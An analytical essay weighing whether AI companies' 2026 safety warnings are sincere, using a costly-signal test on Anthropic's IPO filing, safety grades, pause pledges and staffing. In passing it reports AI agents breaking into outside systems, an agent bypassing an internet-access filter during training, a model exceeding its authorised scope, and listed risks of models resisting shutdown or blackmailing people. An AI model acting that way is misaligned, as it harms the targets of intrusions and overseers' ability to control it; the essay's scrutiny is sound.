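Anthropic's prospectus, published in late October, is a likely place to find warnings aimed at investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The investment theory predicts the opposite.

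Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risks include models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The State of AI argues that these passages deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company is legally liable to prospective investors for what it tells them. But companies mostly face that liability for leaving risks out. A cynical company's lawyers would list them too, so the length of the section is weak evidence of what the founders believe.

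Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance exists partly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but it still means that readers should not treat the filing as a public safety assessment.

The warnings did not deter investors. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion. Including planned private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the total came to more than $107 billion, a record. Revenue had grown by 1,300 per cent in a year, to $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which is a simpler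 explanation for the demand than fear. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August, before Amodei's September essay, to roughly $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing, as growth slowed and cheaper models improved.

OpenAI's plans fit even less well with the theory that fear of AI attracts investment. Legum reports that on 11 September Altman dropped plans to list the company in 2026, citing everything that was happening with AI safety. If fear attracted investors, that would have been a good time to list. Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial reason for the delay until 2027, saying OpenAI wants to see how the market receives its rival.

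The prediction about present harms is hardly better supported, because much of what the companies said in 2026 was about break-ins their own models had just carried out. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, also found no consistent evidence that warnings distract the public. Shoker's example of military AI is stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

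CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026) describes the midterm result as a "stinging rebuke of AI" by voters. If the companies hoped their warnings would win the public over before the election, they failed, and the warnings may even have contributed to the result.

### The costly-signal test

The remaining predictions are about what companies do when safety conflicts with their interests. Economists call an act a costly signal if it shows that whoever does it has a certain trait, because someone without that trait would lose too much by doing it.

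An insincere company takes a safety measure only if the measure costs less than the company gains from it in sales, good publicity or lawsuits avoided. A sincere company also values the harm prevented, so it will take a measure that costs more than those gains, as long as the difference is less than the value it places on preventing the harm. Only measures of this second kind distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one.

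Suppose delaying a model costs a company $500 million in lost sales. If the delay also avoids $600 million in losses from lawsuits and cancelled contracts, even a company that cares only about profit will delay. If it avoids only $100 million, a company will delay only if it values preventing the harm at more than $400 million. If the delay costs $50 billion, even a company that is sincere about safety may refuse, so refusing a sacrifice that large is weaker evidence of insincerity than critics sometimes assume.

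The table shows how much someone should learn from each kind of evidence if they start out thinking a company is as likely to be sincere as not. The percentages are invented.

| What the company does | Share of sincere companies that would | Share of insincere companies that would | Chance that this one is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Makes an expensive sacrifice | 40% | 5% | 89% |
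| Declines to make the sacrifice | 60% | 95% | 39% |

A company's warning about AI is weak evidence that its concern for safety is sincere, because nearly every company would issue one, sincere or not. Making a sacrifice for safety is much stronger evidence of sincerity, while declining to make one is only moderate evidence against it.

A company can be sincere about safety without doing much to restrain development. For example, delaying a model by two weeks may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

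### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Previous grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
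| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

The report's text gives C− as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in its table is D+. Small differences in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, and 2.3 would have earned it another C+.

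The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral examiner. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, and another is whether it took part in the institute's survey. Reviewers chose how to weight the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much these two affected the grades.

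The written findings are more useful than the grades for judging whether commitments restrain anyone. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to any decision about release. A company with rules like these can publish a detailed safety framework without limiting what its chief executive can do.

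The reviewers also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They did not include Anthropic in that finding, but elsewhere criticised the company for weakening its commitments and for "questionable military engagements".

Because the evidence ends in early June, the grades take no account of the July break-ins or of anything the companies did in response.

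### Pledges to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

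Anthropic's change stood out most because the company had built its reputation partly on such promises. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

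By the costly-signal test, the original promise was weak evidence of sincerity, because it required little of the company while no model was near the danger threshold, and the company could rewrite it. Dropping the promise is weaker evidence of insincerity than it may seem. A sincere company might conclude that pausing would only give the lead to a less careful rival, and announcing the change openly hurt the company's reputation more than quietly ignoring the promise would have. The effect on restraint is clearer, because the revised policy permits Anthropic to continue when competitors are only months apart, as frontier companies usually are.

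Around the beginning of June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause as well. The Future of Life Institute points out that these endorsements depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Until those conditions are met, the endorsements require almost nothing of the companies. No company offered to pause first or said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

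### How many people work on safety

A Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint gives an estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

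Glass.ai counted generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programmes, but it will have missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, though none of them supplied a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number.

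Even if the true number were twice as high, it would be under 7 per cent of the workforce. That is a small share for companies that warn of catastrophe, although headcount doesn't measure the computing power and authority that safety staff have. The companies could easily publish the figures, so keeping them secret suggests that they are unflattering. This is only weak evidence, because critics would probably attack any number, and Anthropic's objection that many people combine safety with other work is plausible.

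Computing power is a better measure of commitment, because a company that gives it to safety researchers can't use it to train its next product. But a promise of computing power shows commitment only if the company keeps it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within a year, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

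### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's announcements after the July break-ins are the best-known evidence in the companies' favour. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days later. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

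OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got around a filter on its internet access during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

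A sceptic can point out that these pauses followed security failures and that the August one lasted only two weeks, a small sacrifice. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so even an insincere company would have good reasons to stop and repair its controls. The September pause is stronger evidence because it covered more activities and OpenAI did not know in advance how long it would last. But it was still a response to a containment failure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop training a well-contained model simply because the model had become too capable.

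On balance, the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of sincerity than the August pause, although it restrained deployment more than research. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned a public release in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already paid to develop it, and competitors were releasing new models. Former employees quoted in the Mint column said they had rarely seen a model held back for safety. The motive could still have been commercial, since few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could be liable for the results.

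Anthropic's clearest delay came from security work unrelated to the summer's incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the company postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the weights. A delay of that length is expensive, but the weights are among the company's most valuable property, and even a company with no interest in safety would want to protect them from competitors.

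### Disclosing their own incidents

Companies also deserve some credit for reporting what went wrong, because regulators, journalists and people who want to sue can use an incident report against them. They deserve less credit if someone else would have discovered the incident anyway.

OpenAI's July disclosure looks less voluntary by this standard. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its agents were responsible. OpenAI could have kept quiet, but someone would probably have traced the attack to it. Anthropic followed on 30 July, saying its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Associated Press credits Transluce, an outside evaluation lab that has worked with OpenAI, with revealing that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites.

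Under the test, an admission counts for more when it discloses something outsiders could not have found themselves. One example is OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which an insincere company could have left out with little chance of being caught.

### Binding rules and a voluntary accord

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, and the law Amodei proposed in November would let an agency block Anthropic's own models. These proposals count against the theory that the companies want rules only for others.

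A company risks little, though, by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a rule would cost a company $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming law while President Trump opposes it. The expected cost of endorsing it is at most $500 million, and less if the endorsement hardly changes the odds. Working to pass a bill that is close to a vote would be much better evidence than such an endorsement. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

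It also matters who oversees the companies. The US government already has an agency that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its former head, Conrad Stosz, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the agency but promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works at Transluce, which could gain business from embedded evaluation, so his doubts about it run against his employer's interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the big companies' proposed system amounts to self-regulation.

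The White House accord fits that description. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding. Days before the signing, the Associated Press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI. If both firms that fear catastrophe and firms that think the fear excessive will sign the accord, a company's signature reveals little about its beliefs.

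The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, but it could still do some good if the auditors are independent and publish what they find.

### The Pentagon dispute

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June, argues against calling Anthropic hypocritical because the company "paid a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions. The most obvious example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

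The Mint column puts Anthropic's Pentagon contracts at up to $200 million, only about 1.2 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the refusal meant defying its own government, and CNBC reports that Trump and other senior officials have sharply criticised Anthropic's positions on safety and national security. An insincere company would have found it easier to agree. The refusal also pleased customers and recruits who admire the company's principles, but a cynical firm seems unlikely to have gambled on that.

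This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice something to keep its limits, but the limits are narrow. When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, and that such a use would not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's willingness to lose a contract over autonomous weapons also doesn't show that it would give up its position as a leading AI developer.

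### Slowing down as a public company

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who will have the authority to slow or stop Anthropic's next model now that the company is going public. According to the Los Angeles Times, ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run. Mowshowitz explains that the founders control it through a special class of share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Outside investors therefore could not outvote the founders, either to prevent a slowdown or to force one.

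Anthropic's finances limit the freedom its founders formally have. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, and must pay most of it however its business performs. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued, it would soon have to rely on sales of outdated products to meet those commitments.

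Anthropic acknowledges this conflict to investors, warning that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails, and that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, it will not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a small exception.

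Anthropic would lose far less from a pause that bound everyone than from pausing alone, because its customers would have no newer model to switch to. Sincere and insincere companies alike can therefore prefer a joint pause, so stating that preference is weak evidence of sincerity. If a government offered an enforceable agreement, a company's decision to accept or refuse it would be stronger evidence.
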